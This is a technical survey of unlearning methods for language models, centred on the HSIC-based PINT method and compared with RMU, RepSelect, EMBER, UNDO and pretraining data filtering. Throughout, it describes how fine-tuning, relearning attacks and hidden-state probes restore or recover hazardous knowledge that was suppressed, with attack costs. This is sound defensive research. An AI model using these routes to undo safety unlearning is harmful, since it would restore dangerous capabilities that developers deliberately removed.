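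## An HSIC penalty used to unlearn text and hazardous knowledge

RMU pushes all hazardous text towards one representation. PINT, which Shkabrii and colleagues released in November 2026, is less strict and lets representations of forgotten text differ from one another, provided the differences don't help predict the next token.

HSIC had already appeared in unlearning in a different role. Han, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Independence Criterion in Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, added it to a method that estimates how a classifier's weights would change if some features or labels had been missing from the training data. Their extra loss term is:

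HSIC(inputs, true labels) − α × HSIC(inputs, predicted labels)

The first part of the term doesn't depend on the model, so the term falls when predictions depend more strongly on the inputs. The term protects accuracy and does not remove information. On handwritten digits, with 5% of the data deleted, the new method had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.943, compared with 0.898 for the older method and 0.959 for retraining. It took 9 seconds instead of 199. Han and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and running time, but these don't show whether the model retains any trace of the deleted data.

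### What PINT minimises

Each training step uses a batch of text to forget and a batch to retain. The forget positions are the places in the forgotten text where the next token should become unpredictable. At each one, PINT takes the model's final-layer representation z of the preceding text and the true next token x. It then minimises:

loss = λ × HSIC(z, x) + average of ‖z(r) − z₀(r)‖² / d

The second term keeps the d-dimensional representation z(r) close to the original model's representation z₀(r) at positions r in the retained text. RMU's retain term has the same form but applies to an earlier layer.

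The kernel on representations is Gaussian, and the kernel on tokens is the delta kernel, so "1948" is as different from "1949" as it is from "the". With the delta kernel, HSIC splits into one term per token:

HSIC = Σ p_v² × ‖μ_v − μ‖², summed over all tokens v

Here p_v is the share of forget positions followed by token v, μ_v is the average of the kernel features at those positions, and μ is their average over all forget positions. HSIC is zero when μ_v is the same for every token.

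The factor p_v² gives rare tokens very little weight, as HSIC does with any rare concept. A token that follows 0.05% of positions has a weight 10,000 times smaller than one that follows 5%. Technical knowledge often depends on rare names and numbers, so a low total is weak evidence about the tokens that matter most. If a token occurs only once in a batch, PINT works like a weak version of RMU, because the token's term shrinks as its representation becomes more like the others in the batch.

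On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the forget positions are the answer tokens, and PINT can change every transformer layer. On WMDP, the forget positions are all the tokens in the hazardous text, and PINT can change only the three weight matrices that RMU changes, in layers five to seven.

### From low HSIC to less memorised text

Shkabrii and colleagues connect HSIC to Exact Memorization (EM), the share of forget positions where the model's most probable next token is the true one. They illustrate EM with a simplified nine-token answer about an invented author's parents, a florist and a game developer. If the model no longer predicts "florist", "game" and "developer" but still gets the other six tokens right, EM is 0.67, even though all the facts are gone.

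They therefore subtract a baseline, EM⊥, which is the model's accuracy when the true next tokens are shuffled among the forget positions. It gives credit for guessing common words such as "was", and on TOFU it is about 0.01. Their theorem is:

EM − EM⊥ ≤ C × √HSIC

The constant C measures how sharply the model's predictions change from one representation to another. The proof has four steps:

1. Let f(z, x) be 1 if the model predicts token x from representation z, and 0 otherwise. EM is the average of f over true pairs of representation and next token, and EM⊥ is its average over shuffled pairs.
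2. HSIC is the squared distance between the average kernel features of the true pairs and those of the shuffled pairs.
3. There are finitely many forget positions, so some function h in the kernel's family agrees with f on every combination of representation and token that can occur there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the averages of h over true and shuffled pairs differ by at most the norm of h times √HSIC.
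4. Any part of f that depends only on the token, or only on the representation, has the same average over both kinds of pair. Removing such parts doesn't change the gap, and C is the smallest norm that can be reached this way.

To see why C matters, suppose that half the forget positions precede "doctor" and half precede "florist". All the "doctor" positions share one representation, all the "florist" positions share another, and the model predicts every token correctly. EM is then 1 and EM⊥ is 0.5. In the table, the two representations move closer together while the kernel's bandwidth stays at 1.

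| Distance between representations | HSIC | C | C × √HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.00005 | 71 | 0.5 |

HSIC falls more than 4,000-fold, but the model still predicts everything. The theorem holds because C rises just enough to compensate. To use the bound, a developer therefore has to compute both C and HSIC.

Shkabrii and colleagues did this for models with up to 7 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, C × √HSIC was below its value before unlearning, and the bound and EM both fell as they increased λ. This is good evidence that PINT did more than shrink the representations, at least for the model's own predictions.

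### Other probes and other text

The proof uses only one fact about the model's prediction, which is that it can be computed from the representation. The same argument therefore works for any probe q:

accuracy of q − accuracy of q on shuffled tokens ≤ C_q × √HSIC

But C_q depends on the probe, so measuring C for the model doesn't show how large C_q is. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the model's output step didn't use the tiny difference between the representations and always produced "doctor". The model's constant would be 0, and EM would equal the baseline. A probe that used the difference would still be right every time, with a constant of 71. Constants can be far larger than that. The norm of the cosine function on the striped circle reached about 27,000.

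*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves a related result. If the output step barely responds when the representation moves in a certain direction, that direction can carry any amount of information about a secret while almost none of it reaches the output. The proof assumes Gaussian noise in the representation, but the two-token example doesn't need this assumption.

The bound also covers only the positions where HSIC was measured. A paraphrase, a translation or a multiple-choice question produces different representations, and the theorem doesn't limit what those contain. Fine-tuning changes both C and HSIC, so a bound computed before fine-tuning doesn't apply afterwards.

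Even on the measured positions, a small average gap between EM and its baseline can amount to many tokens. The four Harry Potter books that one benchmark uses as a forget set contain 1.1 million tokens. With a gap of 0.01, the model could still predict about 11,000 more of them correctly than it would by guessing.

### A small RMU loss forces a small HSIC

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that RMU's forget loss limits HSIC. If RMU's target is the vector c·u, p_max is the frequency of the most common next token in the batch, and σ is the bandwidth, then:

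HSIC ≤ (p_max / σ²) × average of ‖z − c·u‖²

The proof starts from the formula with one term per token. A token's term is large only if the features at its positions lie far from the overall mean. Adding up the terms shows that HSIC is at most p_max times the average squared distance of the features from that mean. Measuring from the features of c·u instead can only increase this average, because the mean is the point that minimizes it. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two feature lists is at most the squared distance between the representations divided by σ².

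For example, if the most common token makes up 5% of the batch, the bandwidth is 100, and representations are typically 20 away from RMU's target, HSIC is at most 0.05 × 400 / 10,000, or 0.002.

The reverse does not hold, because HSIC can be zero even when the representations are far from any single target. Suppose half the representations sit at one point and half at another point 100 away, with "doctor" and "florist" equally common at both. The representation carries no information about the next token, so HSIC is zero, but the average squared distance to any single target is at least 2,500. RMU would therefore penalize this arrangement, while PINT would not. To reach exactly zero on a finite forget set, though, PINT would still have to merge representations into groups that each contain the full mixture of next tokens.

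The inequality compares the two losses at the same layer, whereas RMU usually acts on an early layer and PINT on the last. It is still a strong reason not to treat a small HSIC as proof of removal. When RMU's loss is small, HSIC at that layer must also be small, yet fine-tuning an RMU model on ten examples restored nearly all of its hazardous biology knowledge.

### What PINT forgot and what it kept

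Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks. They tried about 2,400 settings in total and plotted the best general performance each method kept at each level of forgetting. The area under this curve is 1 if a method reaches the target without losing any general performance. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best rival averaged 0.90. This is fairer than comparing one setting per method, but the scores reflect what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a developer would get on the first attempt.

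The largest test on hazardous knowledge used Llama-3-70B. PINT lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. This is impressive suppression at this scale, but RMU also brings WMDP accuracy close to guessing, so the score can't show whether PINT removed the knowledge or hid it.

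The clearest advantage over RMU appears on a new benchmark called bioS. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people. Every combination of the eight occupations and eight majors was equally common, so a person's occupation gave no clue to their major. The task was then to remove the occupations of 256 people from the model but keep their majors.

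PINT and RMU both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on majors was about 99% before unlearning and still 97% after PINT, but only 19% after RMU, even when the researchers tuned RMU's layer and other settings. This fits the difference between the two losses, since RMU collapses the representations and PINT needs only to mix them.

However, the benchmark suits PINT unusually well. A batch of 32 questions contains each of the eight occupations about four times, so HSIC can compare several representations for every answer, whereas many tokens in a document about virology occur only once. The model had also learned the occupations through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts more easily than knowledge from the original training.

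PINT's behaviour on TOFU depended strongly on λ. At a weak setting, PINT often left the facts in place, and at a strong one the model mostly gave empty answers. At a moderate setting, the PINT model answered that an invented author's parents were an actor and a professor of literature. The original model had correctly answered a florist and a game developer, and a model that had never seen the author also invented occupations. Some other answers at the moderate setting were gibberish.

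On a set of BBC news articles, knowledge of the content was much harder to remove than the wording. PINT reduced the model's word-for-word reproduction of the articles to the level of a model retrained without them, while keeping 91% of its general performance. Gradient ascent kept 83% and RMU 68%. On questions about the articles' content, no method reached the retrained model's level without losing at least a third of the model's general performance.

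### Undetectable poisons

One benchmark tests for traces of particular training examples. The creators of a 2.7-billion-parameter OLMo model had added random noise to the vectors representing some of its training texts. Shkabrii and colleagues call these altered examples Gaussian poisons and tried to make the model forget 48 of them.

To detect a poison, a researcher computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the vectors of the clean text, then scores how closely that gradient aligns with the noise. The score follows a standard normal distribution if the model was not trained on the noise, and training on the noise shifts it upwards. Detectability rescales the result so that 0 means the scores look the same as for noise the model was not trained on.

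PINT reduced detectability to 0. It kept 91% of the model's general performance, measured by perplexity on clean text, while the best competing method kept 63%. The detectability result is stronger evidence of unlearning than a wrong answer to a question, because the test checks for a trace that need not appear in the model's output.

This result concerns only one statistical test. With only 48 poisons, detectability has a standard error of about 0.08 even for a model that never saw them, so the test could miss a small trace. The researchers also checked each of nine training runs every 25 steps, and choosing the best checkpoint favours readings that are good by chance. Forgetting the noise attached to 48 texts is also a much smaller task than forgetting a field of knowledge that thousands of documents support.

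### Bandwidth, kernel and batch size

PINT sets its bandwidth from the first batch and then keeps it fixed. It sets σ so that 2σ² equals the median squared distance between representations, which gives a typical pair a kernel score of 0.37. On TOFU, the bandwidth was about 100.

When Shkabrii and colleagues fixed the bandwidth at 1, 5 or 10 instead, almost no forgetting took place. At a bandwidth of 10, a typical pair scores about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so each representation is similar only to itself. For m forget positions, HSIC is then approximately:

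HSIC ≈ (1 − Σ p_v²) / m

Nothing in this formula depends on the model's weights, and in the experiment HSIC stayed within 15% of its starting value.

The formula also implies that, with 1,000 forget positions and a varied vocabulary, HSIC would be about 0.001 before any unlearning. A developer who saw this value in a training log and treated it as nearly zero would wrongly conclude that the model had already forgotten everything.

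Recomputing the bandwidth for every batch stops the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking its representations. Doing this changed general performance by at most 0.002 when forgetting matched the retrained model's, so shrinking probably wasn't an important part of how PINT worked on TOFU.

Other choices mattered less. Three alternative kernels gave results within 0.005 of the Gaussian kernel's. Computing HSIC over 32 answers at a time worked best, and other sizes from 4 to 64 lowered general performance by up to 0.031 on the two larger versions of TOFU. All these ablations used TOFU, so it is unclear whether the same settings would be as safe for WMDP, where the text is longer and many important tokens are rare.

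### The linear probe and the missing tests

Shkabrii and colleagues tested for hidden information by training a linear probe at each layer to predict the next token from the model's representation. They trained the probes on TOFU's retain set, applied them to the forget set and reported the accuracy at the best layer. For each method, they used the setting whose level of forgetting was closest to that of a retrained model. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from models unlearned with PINT than from those unlearned with any other method.

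As in Luo and colleagues' test on grammar rules, the probe's training data contains no forgotten answers. The design also resembles an attack by someone who has the model and some ordinary text, but not the forgotten data.

The same design makes the probe easier to defeat. PINT's retain loss keeps the final-layer representations of retained text close to their original values, so a probe trained on them will learn something close to the original model's output step. If unlearning moved the information about forgotten tokens to a different direction, or encoded it nonlinearly, this probe could miss it even though a different probe could recover it.

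The PINT paper reports no nonlinear probe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* used a more demanding test, training a decoder at each layer on some of the forgotten answers and then having it generate others. It found severe leakage in RMU models where linear probes had found none. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong year for a celebrity's stag party, but a decoder attached to layer 28 gave the right one. Because the decoders train on forgotten material, the test needs a control model that was never taught that material. PINT hasn't yet been tested in a comparable way.

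The paper also does not report a relearning test, and no later work appears to have run one on PINT. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to methods based on RMU and NPO, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%.

The bioS benchmark would make it easy to test whether a model still stores occupations after unlearning with PINT. A researcher could fine-tune the unlearned model on the occupations of half the 256 people and test it on the other half. The fine-tuning would provide no information about the second group's occupations, so accuracy well above 12.5% would show that the model still stored them.

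In the WMDP experiments, PINT changed weights in only three matrices, leaving about 97.6% of Zephyr-7B unchanged. Biology and cybersecurity facts stored in the other layers must therefore survive, even if changes in layers five to seven stop them from reaching the output. This is a reason to expect that the model could relearn hazardous knowledge. PINT can change many more weights on TOFU and bioS, so its durability may differ there.

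### Two information penalties without kernels

*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) penalises dependence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of HSIC. The penalty compares the model's average next-token predictions for retained text with its average predictions for retained and forgotten text together. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and can't exceed 1 bit.

The aim is to remove only what the forgotten text adds to the retained data. If the model learned about an event from two newspapers and has to forget one, it may keep the facts that both reported. This makes sense for copyright, but it gives little protection if the retained data also contains part of the hazardous knowledge.

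Forgetting-MarI has a guarantee of the same general form as PINT's theorem. Let S(own) be the model's average surprise at each token of the forgotten text after its own preceding words, and let S(other) be its surprise at the same tokens when it reads retained text instead. Then:

|S(own) − S(other)| ≤ 2√2 / (γ(1 − α)) × √penalty

Here α is the retained share of the combined text, and γ is a lower limit on the model's probabilities for the forgotten tokens in the two contexts. If γ is 0.001 and α is one half, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires a penalty below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. As with PINT, the theorem is correct, but even a tiny penalty may be far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

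For long and varied texts, the method averages the model's predictions over all positions before comparing them, so the penalty depends only on how often the model predicts each token overall. A model could correctly complete every sentence it was meant to forget and still have a penalty of zero if the texts to be forgotten and the texts to be retained used the same words equally often.

In practice, the method did better than this extreme case. It was used to make GPT-2 Large forget sentences about three Harry Potter characters, one after another. The model's next-token accuracy on those sentences ended at 13% to 15%, while its accuracy on retained text stayed at about 60%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text ended at 38.5, compared with 61,550 for gradient difference. A detector that uses perplexity to identify training data gave similar results for the unlearned model and for one that had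 never trained on the forgotten text. But that detector uses only output probabilities, so it can't find knowledge left in the representations or weights.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also works at the output, defining a feature as unlearned when the model's released prediction is independent of that feature. This is a reasonable goal for a provider who shows customers only the predictions, but it offers no protection once someone has the weights.

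Representation Unlearning, the method of Almudévar and Ortega, trains the function f that it adds to an image classifier with this loss:

loss = average of ‖z_r − f(z_r)‖² / 2 + β × average of ‖z − f(z_f)‖² / 2

Here z_r is a retained image, z_f is a forgotten image, and z is any image from the whole training set. The second average is smallest when f maps every forgotten image to the overall mean, so the method collapses representations much as RMU does, but towards a different point.

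Almudévar and Ortega derive the second average as an upper limit on the information that the new representation carries about the forgotten images. This limit is always at least half the total variance of the representations. Even if f gave all the forgotten images the same representation, and so kept no information about them, the limit would still be well above zero. The value of this penalty therefore can't establish independence.

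The method works well for forgetting whole classes. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, it lowered accuracy on five forgotten classes from 71.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on the others only from 73.8% to 73.4%. It was much less effective at forgetting a random tenth of the training photographs. The next table gives the accuracy of an attack that tries to identify photographs used in training.

| Data set | Original model | Representation Unlearning | Retrained model |
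|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.2% | 75.6% | 73.0% |

Almudévar and Ortega describe these results as close to retraining, but the results on the first two data sets are closer to those of the original model. The method leaves the classifier's original weights unchanged, so they suggest that future work apply the same losses to the encoder's own weights, which would take more computation.

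## Methods that aim to keep knowledge from returning under fine-tuning

PINT's loss depends on the representations that a model's current weights produce, and no term in it measures what happens when fine-tuning changes those weights. To make removal last, an objective has to depend on the model after further training, or at least on the direction in which further training would push it.

The toy knowledge model, in which a gate g multiplies each stored answer v_q, shows what such an objective could measure. Suppose an attacker takes one small gradient step on ten facts, with learning rate η. The loss on the other 90 facts changes by roughly:

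change in held-out loss ≈ −η × (gradient on the ten facts · gradient on the 90 facts)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the gate is closed and the table intact, both gradients are −1 for the gate and 0 for everything else. Their dot product is 1, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers the held-out loss by about 0.1. If the gate is open and the table empty, one gradient is nonzero only in ten entries and the other only in the remaining 90, so their dot product is 0. The dot product therefore distinguishes the two cases, while HSIC is zero in both.

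A network can be invariant to a nuisance variable without its unlearning being durable, and the reverse is also possible. A nuisance penalty aims to keep the distribution of representations the same when an input condition such as lighting varies and the weights stay fixed. Durable unlearning requires the model to keep failing the same questions about the removed knowledge after fine-tuning changes its weights.

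*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on relearning time that depends on the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and on the condition number, the ratio of that loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have, but it separates how badly a model fails on the forget set from how hard that failure is to repair.

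### An MMD penalty against harmful fine-tuning

One defence against fine-tuning already uses MMD. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a chat model with this loss:

loss = loss on harmless text + α × noise term − β × loss on harmful text

The noise term uses an MMD with several kernels to push the representations of harmful text towards Gaussian noise, layer by layer. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model's average harmfulness score, as judged by a classifier, rose from 0.05 to 0.73. With the full defence it rose only to 0.12, but with the noise term removed it reached 0.77. This suggests that most of the protection came from the noise term.

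The theory behind the MMD term is less convincing. Rosati and colleagues want to minimise the mutual information between harmful text and its representation, which would require every text to produce the same distribution of representations. But the MMD between a batch of representations and a batch of noise is small whenever the two batches have similar distributions overall. A network could make it small by giving each text its own random-looking vector, which could still identify the text.

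The experiment also measured willingness to give harmful answers, which is different from knowing hazardous facts. Lee and colleagues tested the same defence on Korean and arithmetic, and it deteriorated significantly under stronger relearning attacks of up to 500 steps.

### Invariance to an unrelated task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, borrow a penalty from invariant risk minimisation. That technique trains one model for several environments, such as photographs from different cameras, so that the same final predictor is optimal in all of them. Wang and colleagues treat a fine-tuning dataset as an environment and minimise:

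loss = unlearning loss + λ × (dL/dw at w = 1)²

L is the model's loss on the fine-tuning dataset, and w is a number that multiplies the model's outputs. The penalty is zero when scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce L. Wang and colleagues use a single dataset, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding two more datasets did not help, and using the hazardous text itself worked less well, probably because the penalty then conflicts with unlearning.

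They tested the method by fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on six tasks, five of which were not used in the penalty. The table shows their scores converted into accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a rival method, looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning on six tasks | After one pass through 60 forget-set examples |
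|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64% | 63% | not reported |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with invariance penalty | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | not reported | 40% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with invariance penalty | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| NPO with SAM | 44% | not reported | 46% |

The penalty protected well against fine-tuning on unrelated data but less well against fine-tuning on hazardous text, where SAM did better. The middle column averages results from three points during training, so an attacker who kept the best checkpoint would do somewhat better than that average.

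It isn't obvious from the formula why the method works, because the penalty involves the derivative with respect to one number, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights. That derivative is also already close to zero if a model's probabilities are well calibrated on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. After ordinary NPO, fine-tuning moved the weights partly back along the path that unlearning had taken, with a cosine similarity of −0.41 between the two movements. With the penalty, the similarity was 0.09, so the movements were almost perpendicular.

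This penalty is the "ILU" in ILU-RMU, the model in the forum study that regained 24 points on biology after fine-tuning on mathematics. Protection was much weaker in that test, even though mathematics is the kind of data the penalty uses.

NPO with the penalty takes far less time than TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO took 15 minutes without the penalty and 118 with it, while TAR took 7,442. NPO with the penalty and TAR had the same average accuracy under fine-tuning, about 30%.

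### Editing directions that fine-tuning mostly leaves alone

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) traces the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which it changes the weights. The paper ranks directions inside one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by how much hazardous text varies along them. The top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation in ordinary biology text. These top directions correspond to broad words like "virus" and "outbreaks", while weaker ones respond to narrow facts. A simulated fine-tuning attack put 34% of its weight change within the analysed directions into the top 50. Existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% there, so an attacker naturally reverses their changes.

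RepSelect avoids these shared directions as follows:

1. Briefly fine-tune a small add-on to the model on hazardous text, so that any suppressed behaviour becomes visible. (This made little difference on WMDP.)
2. Run the hazardous text through the model and add up the gradients for each feed-forward weight matrix, without changing the weights.
3. Split each summed gradient into directions ranked by strength, using a singular value decomposition.
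4. Shrink the strongest 512 directions. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps only a hundredth of its original contribution.
5. Discard the add-on and change the weights once, using what is left of the gradient.

Sondej and colleagues tested it on WMDP's biology questions by fine-tuning the unlearned model for ten passes on 282 sentences covering half of the facts, then measuring the probability it gave to correct answers about the other half. The probabilities are per token, and those given for the fine-tuned model are the highest over the ten passes.

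| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After fine-tuning on related facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

An attacker who knew about the method and worked only in the weaker directions reached 2.7%, less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 64.0% to 63.8%.

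NPO scores poorly here mainly because it had removed very little knowledge before the attack. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had moved by a small fixed amount, and NPO reached that limit early. The table therefore shows that RepSelect removes more knowledge for the same side effects. RepSelect's small rise under attack, from 2.0% to 3.8%, is the evidence that its removal is durable. Every rival still ended above 11% at looser limits, so RepSelect's advantage doesn't depend on one strict setting.

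This result is limited evidence about removing hazardous knowledge. The unlearning text included paraphrases of every tested fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether RepSelect removes dangerous facts that nobody listed. The experiment also had no control model that had never learned the facts, so we can't tell whether such a model would also get 3.8%.

Other work from 2026 supports the general idea. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also targets the minor components of representations, and adding its method to RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions after relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) examines an earlier proposal to move the weights as far as possible from their original values. Random damage also moves the weights far, and the paper finds that robustness correlates better with how selectively an update changes the weights that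 matter for the forget set than with distance.

### Editing the vectors for individual tokens

Most unlearning methods do not change the token embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors contain some knowledge. For example, the vector for "Hogwarts" can share components with those for "Harry" and "wand".

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, introduce EMBER, which approximates each token's vector as a weighted sum of shared directions. It finds the directions that mostly belong to tokens from text about the unwanted concept, and asks another language model to check them. It then edits the vector e_t of each affected token t:

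new e_t = e_t − δ × Σ Y_it z_i, summed over the concept's directions i

Here z_i is a direction, Y_it is the amount of that direction in token t, and δ sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept.

Suslik and colleagues tested removing 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two models. They fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept, then asked it four-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered to between 70% and 76% accuracy when edited with earlier methods. When edited with EMBER and a related change to the feed-forward layers, its accuracy rose only from 29% before fine-tuning to 35% after, and guessing would give 25%.

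The 35% figure is impressive, but the edit may work by making the concept's words hard for the model to process. Facts in the middle layers could survive and become available again once someone repairs a few dozen vectors or describes the concept in other words. Hazardous biology would also be harder than Harry Potter, because most of its vocabulary is also used in ordinary medicine.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

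A developer can avoid having to find the stored knowledge in a model's weights by training a new, randomly initialised network, as in the Korean experiment. The teacher in that experiment was an English-only model, which a developer would not normally have. Lee and colleagues then used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. They applied a standard unlearning method to a model and trained a new network to match its next-token probabilities. The new network relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

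To save computation, their UNDO method damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The damaged network then learns to match the unlearned one. A larger α removes more of the old weights and requires more retraining. At its strongest, UNDO resisted attacks of up to 500 steps as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

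These results come from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and retrained it on text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and some other methods balanced resistance and MMLU performance similarly well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short retraining, which is plausible but untested at this scale.

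### Never learning it

The strongest evidence that knowledge can be kept out of a model durably comes from models that were never trained on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Weaker versions passed flagged documents to a classifier, which could reinstate them. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the training computation.

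Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 37%. In a harder version that scores each answer separately, filtering lowered accuracy from 36% to between 24% and 27%, about the level of guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

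The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous topics. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored no hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly broke Circuit Breaking, a defence that, like RMU, displaces the representations of harmful text.

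This is still a modest obstacle to someone who has the right data. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $170 at the $5 per chip-hour used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The same paper puts the cost of a similar attack on a protein model at $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good hazardous text to be the harder part. Premise 4 therefore supports only the claim that restoring knowledge takes as much work as teaching it.

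A model that never learned hazardous information can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract before each question, the models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model processes such text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

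### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models had about a billion parameters.

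| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. General performance fell slightly, and the suppressed model did slightly worse than the filtered one on ordinary biology.

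The effect of filtering lasted through only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two experiments measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning the specific facts tested in WMDP. The models, topics and filters also differed.

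The suppressed model relearned the knowledge more slowly than a model trained without the documents, so slow relearning doesn't show that knowledge is absent. Gradient ascent had left the model worse at medicine than if it had never learned the subject, and fine-tuning had to repair that damage first. On medical questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering in resisting relearning had disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning attack.

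### Where a kernel penalty could fit

Apart from the MMD defence of Rosati and colleagues, no published experiment appears to combine any of these methods with an MMD or HSIC penalty. The discussion below is therefore inferred from how the methods work.

Distillation looks like the best method to combine with PINT. It needs a teacher whose outputs lack the unwanted knowledge but are otherwise good, whatever the teacher's weights still store. Lee and colleagues found that a teacher with a worse balance between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest produced a worse student. PINT achieved a much better balance than RMU on bioS, so it might produce a better teacher. However, the student learns from all of the teacher's output probabilities, while PINT's theorem covers only the top prediction, so the student could still learn a correct answer that the teacher consistently ranks second.

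RepSelect's filter works on gradients, so a developer could apply it to the gradient of an HSIC penalty. But a Gaussian kernel responds mostly to directions in which representations vary a lot, and these may be the shared directions that RepSelect suppresses. A narrower bandwidth or rescaled representations might help. Combining EMBER with PINT, as used on WMDP, would be simpler because the two change different weights.

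Wang and colleagues added their penalty to the losses of RMU and NPO, and it could be added to PINT's loss in the same way. A more demanding version would compute HSIC twice, once on the current model and once after a simulated fine-tuning step. In the toy model with a closed gate, one step on ten facts raises g to 0.1, and HSIC on the other 90 answers rises from 0 to about 0.005 with a bandwidth of 1. If the gate started slightly below zero, the step would bring it to zero, but the answers would be readable before the step. Both HSIC values can be zero for any ten facts the attacker might have only if the table no longer contains the answers.

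A real attacker can take thousands of fine-tuning steps, and simulating even a few takes a lot of compute, as TAR's running time shows. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Adding HSIC to such a simulation would better measure what can be recovered from the model after each attack, but the simulation would still cover only the attacks the developer thought to include.
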